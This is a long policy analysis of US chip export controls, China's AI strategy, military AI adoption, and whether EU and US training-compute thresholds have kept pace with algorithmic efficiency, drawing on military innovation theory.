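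If a company releases a better model every four months, a force that takes 30 days to integrate each one has the latest model for about three months out of every four. A force that takes six months is always at least one model behind. The 30-day target that Dotterrer discussed matters most when models improve quickly, and less if each new model is only slightly better. Dotterrer's case for speed rests partly on efficiency. By the essay's figures, open-weight models trail the best by about three months, and frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within a year.

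The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* explains how the strategy tries to speed up adoption. The strategy names seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge, which pairs elite units with outside inventors; Agent Network, which applies AI agents to planning and running battles; and GenAI.mil, which gives ordinary staff access to commercial models. Every service and command then had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own modelled on these. A "barrier removal board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy also counts compute among America's advantages, so it adds a push for adoption to the compute-centred approach rather than replacing it.

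The institute saw three ways this could fail: pooling data gives spies more to steal, rapid updates could leave the Pentagon dependent on a few AI companies, and officials might not comply. It recommended tracking how long a tool takes to reach first real use and how quickly a unit can restore the old version if a new one fails. These would be better tests than the 30-day target, which a service could meet by installing a model that hardly anyone uses.

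There is little evidence of results, and it isn't encouraging. In August 2026, seven months after the launch, Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* found that American defence programmes typically took five to ten years from concept to deployment. Ruzic also argues that officials still focus on whether a weapon is accurate and reliable, and give too little weight to what each success costs and how soon engineers can field an improvement. The main comparison is Russia's Lancet, an exploding drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and that its makers can modify within weeks. Russia's claim that the Lancet hits its target 77.7% of the time deserves suspicion. Slow weapons programmes are also weak evidence about GenAI.mil, because software spreads more easily than drones.

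Fast adoption also carries risks. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that competitive pressure can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation and debate. They want doctrine that states where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decision and where a human must decide. Such doctrine is more urgent when a board can waive requirements every month, because some of the waived requirements will be tests that would have found faults.

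### What China chose and what it had to accept

China has responded to the controls by building its own chips, training efficient models and publishing many of them, and spreading AI quickly through its economy and armed forces. Until December 2025, it was largely making the best of a shortage, because Chinese companies could not legally import the best American chips and had to get more from weaker ones.

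The H200 licences changed that. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on the licence records, reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Part of the reason was continued scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Beijing was also holding back approval for hundreds of thousands of the chips.

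*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, deciding case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese chipmakers were taking over the home market. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number Commerce had approved. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that shipments have since stopped.

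So some of China's chip shortage in 2026 was its government's choice, even though Chinese developers had plainly wanted the chips. A company like DeepSeek is affected in much the same way whether Beijing or Washington blocks its purchases.

Publishing models is more clearly a choice. It wins users abroad and lets Chinese companies build on one another's work, as several did within months of R1. It also suits a developer short of chips, because whoever downloads the model supplies the compute to run it. Efficient design began more as a necessity, but Chinese companies would have reason to continue it even if the controls ended. Ruzic makes a similar point about weapons, arguing that China has the money to avoid the hard choices that sanctions forced on Russia but appears to be copying some of them anyway.

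The Chinese government's policy is to deploy AI widely. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 Chinese military contract notices for AI from 2023 and 2024, which found that state-owned companies and defence institutes dominated but many smaller, newer suppliers also won work. These notices show that the military bought AI, but not that soldiers use it well. Ruzic thinks China adopts military AI faster than the United States, but acknowledges inferring this from outward signs because Chinese institutions are so opaque.

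Beijing may also have misjudged compute. The approved H200 chips it turned down would have added roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies were expected to be renting abroad by the end of 2026. Beijing could do without them while that rented supply was growing. But in November Washington moved to restrict the rented supply too, at a time when DeepSeek was rationing free users' access and domestic chips had waiting lists of more than a year. If the next two or three years decide who leads in AI, refusing the H200s may prove a very serious mistake.

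The decision is easier to defend in the long term. Chinese chipmakers need sales to fund better factories, and every large order for H200s would have gone to a foreign competitor. China can also power less efficient chips more easily than most countries, since Dotterrer puts its generating capacity at more than double America's. American supply has also been unreliable. Within eight months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again and then licensed a far better chip, so Chinese planners could reasonably expect another reversal. Whether the decision proves right depends on how fast Chinese factories improve, which neither government can know yet.

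### Learning or instability?

None of the American changes was mainly a response to algorithmic efficiency. That isn't necessarily a failure. If the controls exist to preserve a lead, a method that helps both sides gives officials little reason to rewrite them. But under the 2022 notice, the controls were also meant to keep computing power from particular military and surveillance uses, and a given use needs less compute every year. Delay in closing any gap therefore undermines that aim, even when the gap has nothing to do with algorithms. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it falls nearly fivefold in the 17 months before Washington acted on the H20, and about thirtyfold in the 37 months between BIS's first question about cloud access and the rule that addressed it.

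The October 2023 revision is the best example of US officials learning. They saw that one of their measures had failed, replaced it with two that were harder to get around, and answered 43 public comments on the original rule. The new limits still allowed the H20, but Nvidia had to reduce performance much more to meet them than it had to meet the old ones.

The H20 decisions of 2025 look quite different. Officials made opposite decisions in April and July, although the chip was the same and they had learned nothing about it that would justify the reversal. Morrison Foerster describes the history since 2022 as a long tightening "in fits and starts", which is fair for most of the period but understates how far policy swung. The best chip that China could legally buy in December 2025 was nearly seven times as powerful as the best it could buy in July. In 2026, Commerce hurried licences through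 in the spring, and the Treasury wrote new restrictions in the autumn. The main change between those two policies was who controlled them.

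## Have compute thresholds kept pace?

The US government rewrote its chip controls repeatedly between 2022 and 2026. It also set two compute thresholds and dropped each within fifteen months. The European Union's compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, although the Act requires the European Commission to amend the figure when necessary.

The 10^25 threshold is clearly out of date. Which way it should move depends on whether the law is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability or to follow the most advanced models.

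### The European rules

Article 51 of the AI Act uses a compute threshold as a proxy for "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal standard therefore rises as those models improve. Crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets the standard, and the Commission can decide that a model above the threshold doesn't meet it or that one below the threshold does.

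A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks such capabilities. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that the developer has to prove this. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with other evidence of what it can do. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, rather than from the date of the rejection.

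The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria, according to a Commission Q&A, include tests of the model's abilities, its number of users and its access to tools. This power exists for models like DeepSeek's V3, which took about a third of 10^25 FLOP to train. It isn't publicly clear whether the Commission has used this power yet.

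The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. The Commission may raise or lower the value, or add further thresholds, so that the rule "continues to single out the most advanced models". This requires no new law and no agreement with other countries, so it is far easier than revising a naval treaty.

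Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets no timetable for updating the compute threshold and leaves the European Commission to decide when an amendment is necessary. By contrast, the Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or policing, every year.

### The American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order required the Commerce Department to update these conditions regularly, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had finalised its first reporting rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order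 showed that compute-based reporting is workable, though nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to mislead.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 used 10^26 as well, for controls on exporting the parameters of closed models. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. This exemption would have kept the rule roughly up to date with the technology without anyone revising the threshold. The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main requirements took effect, so nobody knows how well the exemption would have worked.

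Both federal thresholds were dropped for reasons other than improved algorithms. The 10^26 figure remains in state law, most importantly in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other later modifications as well as for the original training. Every developer of a model above the threshold has some duties, but the heaviest, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

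SB 53 also has the review timetable that the European law lacks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions are still appropriate and recommend any changes. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and how easily outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

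New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and lawmakers agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53.

| Rule | Threshold | How it can change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | By delegated act, with no timetable | In force, threshold unchanged |
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | By Commerce Department rules | Revoked in January 2025 |
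| US diffusion rule (2025) | 10^26, for exports of closed models' parameters | Exemption rises with the best open-weight model | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | By the legislature, after yearly recommendations | In force, first review due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | By the legislature, with annual reports from a new state office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

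### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose that in December 2023 a certain ability took exactly 10^25 FLOP to build into a model. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs

10^25 / *r*^*t* FLOP

The table applies three of the annual rates from the earlier comparison of estimates to the three years that have passed. The rental cost assumes the speed that DeepSeek's chips achieved in training V3 and the same price of $2 an hour per chip. On these assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million.

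| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall after three years | Compute needed in December 2026 | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 3.9× | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.2 million |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $600,000 |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10^22 FLOP | $16,000 |

Even at the lowest rate, reaching this ability now takes only about a quarter of the compute at which the European presumption begins. The threefold rate is unremarkable, and a great many companies can afford $600,000. The bottom row is hard to believe, because the ability was near the frontier three years ago.

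A model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would still be subject to some of the AI Act's rules. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, and developers of general-purpose models have to document them and have a copyright policy. But the developer of this model wouldn't have the duties that matter most for safety, which are to evaluate the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to the Commission. At 10^22 FLOP, the documentation and copyright rules probably wouldn't apply either.

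While the compute needed for the old ability was falling, the largest training runs were growing. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre titled *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, put the growth at four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Suppose the Commission had wanted to keep its threshold at the same distance below those runs. At fourfold a year, it would by now have raised the figure by

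4^3 = 64

to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. To keep catching the ability from 2023, at the threefold rate, it would have had to lower the figure to 3.7 × 10^23. These two thresholds are more than 1,700 times apart, and the actual one is somewhere in between, too low for one purpose and too high for the other.

In a hypothetical scenario from December 2026, a small company uses good methods to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has the ability that the law presumed to be risky in 2023, but the presumption doesn't cover it because it was trained with too little compute. A larger company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a small fraction of what the leaders use, yet the company must carry out the full set of evaluations.

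Whether these are mistakes depends on the law's aim. Covering the larger company's model is wrong only if the law is supposed to follow the frontier, because the model is far more capable than one of the same size would have been in 2023. In that case, missing the small company's model hardly matters, because three-year-old abilities are no longer among the most advanced.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities and the Commission's account of the threshold's purpose both clearly suggest that the threshold should track the most advanced models. On that reading, the figure should go up. But people worry about advanced models because of the harm they might do, and a model that could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out. It may become less dangerous if hospitals have used the better model to fix their security weaknesses.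 Erben and colleagues make this point in general terms and treat society's adaptation to AI as a possible reason to raise the threshold, but counting FLOP can't measure whether that adaptation has happened.

### How many models the thresholds cover

In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028.

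| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute that the world would devote to AI. One detailed estimate had this growing 3.4-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight:

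(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions developers used from 2017 to 2023.

Those proportions are quite regular. When the models in one group each use ten times as much training compute as those in another, the group as a whole has usually received about ten times as much compute, so the two groups contain roughly the same number of models. Developers therefore train about as many models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as between 10^24 and 10^25, as long as the largest runs are big enough to fill both ranges.

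This explains why a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Suppose, as a simplification, that developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold range of compute. When the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, only one range lies above the European threshold, so 15 new models cross it that year. Once the largest run reaches 10^27 FLOP, two ranges lie above the threshold and 30 new models cross it. The earlier models are still on the market, so the total grows faster each time.

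A threshold that moves with the largest training run doesn't have this problem. Kumar and Manning estimate that the number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute will stay at about 14 to 16 a year through 2028, though the 90% interval is 6 to 35.

These forecasts only approximate a regulator's workload. They include some models that will be available only in China, where European law doesn't apply, and models that generate only images or video, which the Act may not cover. They leave out companies that heavily modify someone else's model, which can take on duties of their own. Their data also stop in 2023, before reasoning models led developers to put more of their compute into post-training and inference. Even so, the number of models above the threshold will probably rise. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming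 test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross 10^25 within months.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the present threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. One of the four, Lennart Heim, had defended thresholds with Koessler the year before, so the recommendation comes from people who want the system to work. In April 2025, the higher threshold would have cut the number of models covered from about 30 to two. By the end of 2028, on median forecasts, it would only halve the number. The compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a single tenfold increase in the threshold delays the problem by about that long.

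### Three years without a revision

In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans to update its threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

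By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to changing the compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In an internal planning document from that February, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But it put off the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

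In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems and changed dozens of articles, but not Article 51, which sets the compute threshold. This may have been deliberate, because the Commission had said a year earlier that it preferred to handle the threshold separately. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. The member states' AI Board discussed recent technological developments on 18 November, but the account of the meeting by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no change to the threshold. There was still no sign of a change by early December, and the board isn't due to meet again until March.

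The delay has a reasonable defence. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Changing the threshold shortly before that would have confused companies preparing to comply. Covering too many models is also safer than covering too few, since an unnecessary evaluation wastes money but a missed one might lead to much greater harm. The Commission was also under pressure from France and Germany to go easy on their companies, and may have had good reasons to hold back.

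This defence is weaker for models below the threshold. The Act relies on designation to catch small but dangerous models, and the Commission postponed the criteria that would make designation predictable. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether postponed items might still come out in 2026. If they didn't, the Commission would have left the threshold unchanged and also neglected the main remedy for the models it misses.

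Covering too many models also becomes less safe when few people are available to assess them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That would be about one person for each model above the threshold in April 2025, and there are surely more such models now. The July amendments require the EU to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "adequate resources", but they don't specify a number. If the unit divides its time among all the models the presumption covers, it will have less time for the few that matter most.

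### What training compute leaves out

Even a perfectly chosen training-compute threshold would miss whatever extra inference adds to a model's abilities. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first filter but can't regulate what happens after training. A model that is fairly harmless with a small inference budget can be much more capable with a large one, and customers the developer has never met may choose that budget.

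Distillation leaves a different gap, because a distilled model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 closed part of this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. But distillation often costs much less than that, and a regulator may struggle to prove where a model's training data came from.

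Compute thresholds can also miss large improvements to existing models. As a rough rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, so the rule didn't apply. But another company making the same change would have fallen far short of a third, despite turning an ordinary chatbot into one of the best reasoning models. The Commission calls the one-third test only an indication, so it could still hold such a company responsible.

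Finally, regulators rely on the compute total that the developer reports. Uuk describes an open letter from November 2026 in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' figures. Erben and colleagues suggest having developers calculate their compute by both methods the Commission accepts, because a large mismatch would be a warning sign. They also want protection for employees who report violations.

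### The alternatives and their costs

Some lawmakers would rather regulate companies than models. A rule that covers every large AI developer doesn't depend on how many FLOP any model took to train, so more efficient algorithms can't weaken it. It can also cover distilled models, heavy use of inference and models that a company uses only internally. But it misses the small developers that efficiency gains make more capable. Such a rule wouldn't cover a company with 50 employees and $600,000 of rented compute, whatever its model could do.

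SB 53 is not a law of this kind, despite its revenue test. A company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the test only narrows the group that the compute threshold has already picked out. This keeps burdens off start-ups but does nothing about models that stay under the threshold through better algorithms.

Testing what models can do is the most direct approach, and European law already allows it, since Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But tests are expensive, and they come after training, when thieves could already steal the model. Regulators also need agreed tests. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's researchers. Erben and colleagues note that researchers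 still don't understand well how a model's abilities relate to the risk it poses, so even a good score might be hard to turn into a legal duty.

They also suggest a cheaper way to use test results, in which the regulator investigates any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer reports. They meant this as a check on false reports, but it would also pick out distilled models and ones with unusually good algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. It would probably have flagged DeepSeek's V3. But Mertens and colleagues found that one company's models could differ 41-fold in efficiency, so a strict test would produce many false alarms and a loose one would miss many of the models it should catch. Still, an investigation costs far less than a full evaluation, and regulators could start with public benchmark scores.

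Rules on inference would cover what happens after training. *Beyond Training* examines twenty possible measures, such as monitoring how people use a model or limiting their access, and finds that companies already run the basic technology for fifteen of them. Most of these measures work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't very skilled. None is adequate against a capable state. The measures also have less effect on models that people download and run themselves. Checking inference can also intrude on privacy because it can mean looking at what people ask, whereas a regulator can check a training run without learning anything about the public.

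A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at one tenth of the largest known run, which would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if that run took 5 × 10^26. A developer that knew the size of the largest run could work out before training whether its model would be covered, which it could not do under Hooker's proposal to examine a fixed share of each year's models.

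That is a big proviso, because the leading companies mostly keep their compute secret. A single company could also raise the threshold tenfold by training a model ten times larger than anyone else's. Its rivals might then immediately escape their duties, even though their models were as capable as before. Erben and colleagues offer what they see as a sturdier version, which bases the threshold on the trend in large training runs. This would reduce the danger.

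Raising the threshold to follow the frontier also means missing more small models with dangerous abilities. If the threshold rises fourfold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, the gap between them widens twelvefold every year. A moving threshold therefore needs to be combined with another measure, such as designation or the check for unusually good performance, to catch these models. The Commission would probably do best to raise its presumption to 10^26 FLOP, which would let its small evaluation unit concentrate on the leaders, and to publish designation criteria at the same time. Raising the presumption alone would please France and Germany but leave more of the risky small models uncovered.

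Regular review is the simplest remedy and can be combined with any of the others. Erben, Negele and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold every six months, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of only 1.7 between reviews, compared with a factor of 27 since 2023. Even if they become ten times as efficient each year, it falls by a factor of 3.2 between reviews.

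Reviewing thresholds every six months has real but manageable drawbacks. Companies dislike rules that may change that often, especially if a training run takes several months, though a transition period would help. Good evidence on efficiency is harder to get. Erben and colleagues consider large experiments on the question prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could pay for smaller ones, like those that Gundlach's team ran. A review also can't settle what the threshold is for, and officials who haven't agreed on its purpose may look at the same evidence twice a year and leave the threshold unchanged each time. California's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will be an early sign of whether a fixed timetable makes a difference.

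## Does the military comparison hold?

The European threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP through three years of rapid change, much as French doctrine stayed the same through the 1930s. The comparison means little unless the two delays have similar causes. Several scholars have applied research on military innovation to AI, but mostly to study how armed forces adopt it. This report extends that research to chip controls and compute thresholds, and the judgements below about how well each theory fits are also its own.

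### What armies and AI officials have in common

Diplomats in the 1920s measured navies by tonnage because they had no way to measure seamanship. Officials count chips and FLOP for a similar reason, since nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

In both settings, some people gain or lose from the choice of policy. Officers between the wars had built careers on bombers or battleships. Nvidia earns more when export controls are loose, and Anthropic gains when its Chinese rivals are short of chips. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed to H200 sales in exchange for a 25% tariff, so the US government also stands to earn money from chips it used to block.

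Rivals also hide what they can do. Germany understated the weight of its warships, and the leading AI companies keep most of their compute figures secret.

Decisive tests are rare in both fields, though this is less obvious for AI. A new model can show whether an ability still takes as much compute as it used to, but not whether a lead in compute brings a lasting military or economic advantage, which is the belief behind the chip controls. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, compares AI with electricity and predicts that its largest effects on military power will come only after a long delay. If so, nobody will know for decades whether the controls were worth it. However, the paper also says that new technologies may now be spreading faster than they used to.

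### Where the comparison breaks down

Armed forces can hold a mistaken belief for years because nothing in peacetime contradicts it. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, gives the example of American submarine commanders, who trained before the Second World War to stay hidden and find their targets by sonar. By Rosen's count, sonar directed only 31 of their 4,873 known attacks during the war. In 1942, the navy replaced 30% of its submarine commanders with more aggressive ones.

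AI officials have much less excuse for that kind of mistake. New models and their public test scores come out every month, so if the Commission had thought that 10^25 FLOP still marked the frontier, it would have learned otherwise long ago. The delay in revising the threshold therefore probably has a cause other than lack of practice.

Private companies also make most of the technical choices in AI. Cronin distinguishes closed periods of innovation, when governments control expensive and secret programmes, from open ones, when businesses and amateurs experiment with technology that anyone can buy. Battleships, radar and nuclear weapons came from a closed period. Cronin thinks the late nineteenth century, when tinkerers invented the radio and the aeroplane, is a better guide to the present. If so, the military comparison is weaker, because it relies heavily on tanks, carriers and radar.

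But AI in 2026 is partly open and partly closed. A model that matches last year's best is open technology in Cronin's sense, because thousands of people can download and modify it. The largest training runs are closer to a closed programme, except that companies rather than governments run them. The interwar cases may therefore be a better guide to competition at the frontier, which chip controls are meant to influence, than to the spread of older abilities, which is the main problem for thresholds.

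Methods change faster in AI as well. Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that the gap between a new military technology and the doctrine for using it has shrunk from years to months, so the danger now is that forces adopt AI before they have worked out how to use it. India, for example, deployed an AI air-defence system in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes much slower change. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, notes that the US Army took twelve years to settle on a new fitness test. Drawing on Horowitz and Ding, Steckler finds large cultural, bureaucratic and industrial barriers to AI in peacetime. A major war would lower most of them, but perhaps too late to help. Kreps and Steckler disagree partly because they use different examples. Kreps draws heavily on software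 and on forces already at war, whereas Steckler studies autonomous drones in a peacetime bureaucracy. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) also distinguishes invention from adoption, and notes that NATO cannot make its members adopt anything.

The military comparison fits the legal threshold worst. Doctrine is a belief about how to win, and an army that gets it wrong may lose a war. A compute threshold only sorts out which models need a closer look. A regulator can use one without believing that compute decides anything important, as long as it sorts better than chance and costs little. Chip controls are closer to doctrine because they rest on something like a theory of victory, in which more compute leads to better AI and better AI to national power. Yet the clearest delay is in the legal threshold, which the EU has left unchanged while the US has repeatedly revised its chip controls.

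### Did outsiders force the November rule?

Posen expects an organisation to keep refining its usual methods until alarmed political leaders make it change. The November 2026 rule on rented chips seems to fit this well, because the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, had been reluctant to act, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule.

Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six senior sources, describe a dispute over a related measure to act against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump approved such action in May, in August and again on 5 November, but the sources say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up each time. On 5 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent and three other senior officials raised the dispute with Trump in the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the measure would start a trade war. Trump sided with the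 others. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

The episode broadly fits Posen's theory, but the people don't fill the roles it gives them. Posen expects resistance from professionals attached to their routines, whereas Lutnick is a political appointee who had a policy argument as well as Nvidia's lobbying behind him. The career staff may even have been the more cautious party, since Kessler reportedly had to press them to approve H200 sales faster. The president also approved the sales three times in six months without getting them done, so we shouldn't assume that pressure from the top is enough.

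The outsiders didn't bring a new doctrine either. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls", and it still limits computing power. The idea also predates the scandal. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported in August that a small group inside the administration was preparing such a rule. Posen's theory helps explain how a stalled policy started moving, but it has not yet been tested on a case in which outsiders made officials reconsider their focus on compute.

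### Promotion and the army's AI specialists

Rosen's theory that a new method needs a promotion path for the people who master it has better support. In a programme launched in 2019, the US Army sends its Artificial Intelligence Scholars to graduate school for two years, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, and then has them build AI tools for the army for two more. *The Army Built an AI Talent Pipeline* (Fairbank 2026, Modern War Institute) reported that the army had considered seven of these officers for on-time promotion to major and selected four. More than 80% of captains normally succeed.

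The trouble is partly arithmetic. Before the promotion board meets, a captain also needs about six months of military education and at least a year in a key job, such as commanding a company. Together with the programme, that takes

4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 years

An officer has only about four and a half years between becoming a captain and facing the promotion board. A captain usually needs at least three top ratings to become a major, but the army's rules let a senior officer give the top rating to no more than half of the people being rated. The scholars all go to the same unit after graduate school, so they compete with one another for top ratings, which hurts their chances of promotion.

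With only seven people, a result this bad would happen by luck about 15% of the time even if each had exactly an 80% chance of promotion. Fairbank insists that the result isn't a statistical anomaly, but the timetable is much better evidence for that than the promotion figures are. Fairbank is also a graduate of the programme and so has an interest in how the army treats its members. The army created a formal career track for AI officers in December 2025, and thirteen more scholars were due to go before a board the following month, so the situation may have improved since.

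Fairbank found that infantry officers built the best tools for infantry. A separate track could solve one problem, but Fairbank fears that the army will lose this knowledge if it moves all its AI experts into a specialism of their own. The logistics branch counts data jobs towards promotion, which is a neater solution. Daniels (2023), in *How revisiting naval aviation’s lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, credits Admiral Moffett with similarly keeping aviators inside the navy's ordinary officer corps, where they could rise to command carriers and fleets.

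All this supports the view that adoption is difficult and that a country can own most of the world's chips and still use them badly. It has little bearing on the civilians who write chip controls, because their careers may depend on different things.

### Is compute a dominant indicator?

In Gartner's theory, the dominant indicator is the number officials use to judge whether their strategy is working. Writing the rules in FLOP and TPP doesn't show that officials use compute this way, since police can enforce a speed limit without judging road safety by how fast people drive.

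By that test, compute isn't dominant. CAISI estimates how far Chinese models lag, European law compares models with the most advanced ones, and the Pentagon wants to measure how quickly its units adopt them. Governments regulate compute largely because it is convenient, but they also monitor capability.

Gartner's other idea, that officials respond to sudden changes and overlook steady ones, may be more useful. Even if the compute needed for an ability falls threefold every year, the rate of decline is steady, so no single year gives officials a reason to call an urgent meeting. The release of DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, prompted American officials to discuss the H20 within days. Overlooking steady change could explain why the European threshold has not changed. So could lobbying, or a wish to wait until enforcement began. Only records of what the Commission's officials were watching could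 show which explanation is right.

Misleading indicators are a more immediate danger in the military use of AI. Steckler cites an official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets American operators could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, but the campaign still struggled to achieve its strategic aims. Steckler compares these target counts to the counts of sorties and bombs that were a poor measure of success in Vietnam.

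### Would dropping the controls have been a harmful innovation?

If Washington had scrapped its chip controls in February 2025 because of DeepSeek, the decision would have been premature, since DeepSeek's success was weak evidence that the controls couldn't work.

However, it would not quite have been the mistake Kuo describes, in which a force with too many commitments and too little money cuts a proven capability to pay for an unproven one. The United States was not short of compute, and it didn't have to give up chip controls to speed up adoption. Unlike British artillery by 1918, the controls had also not proved themselves by 2025, since China's lag had not visibly grown under them.

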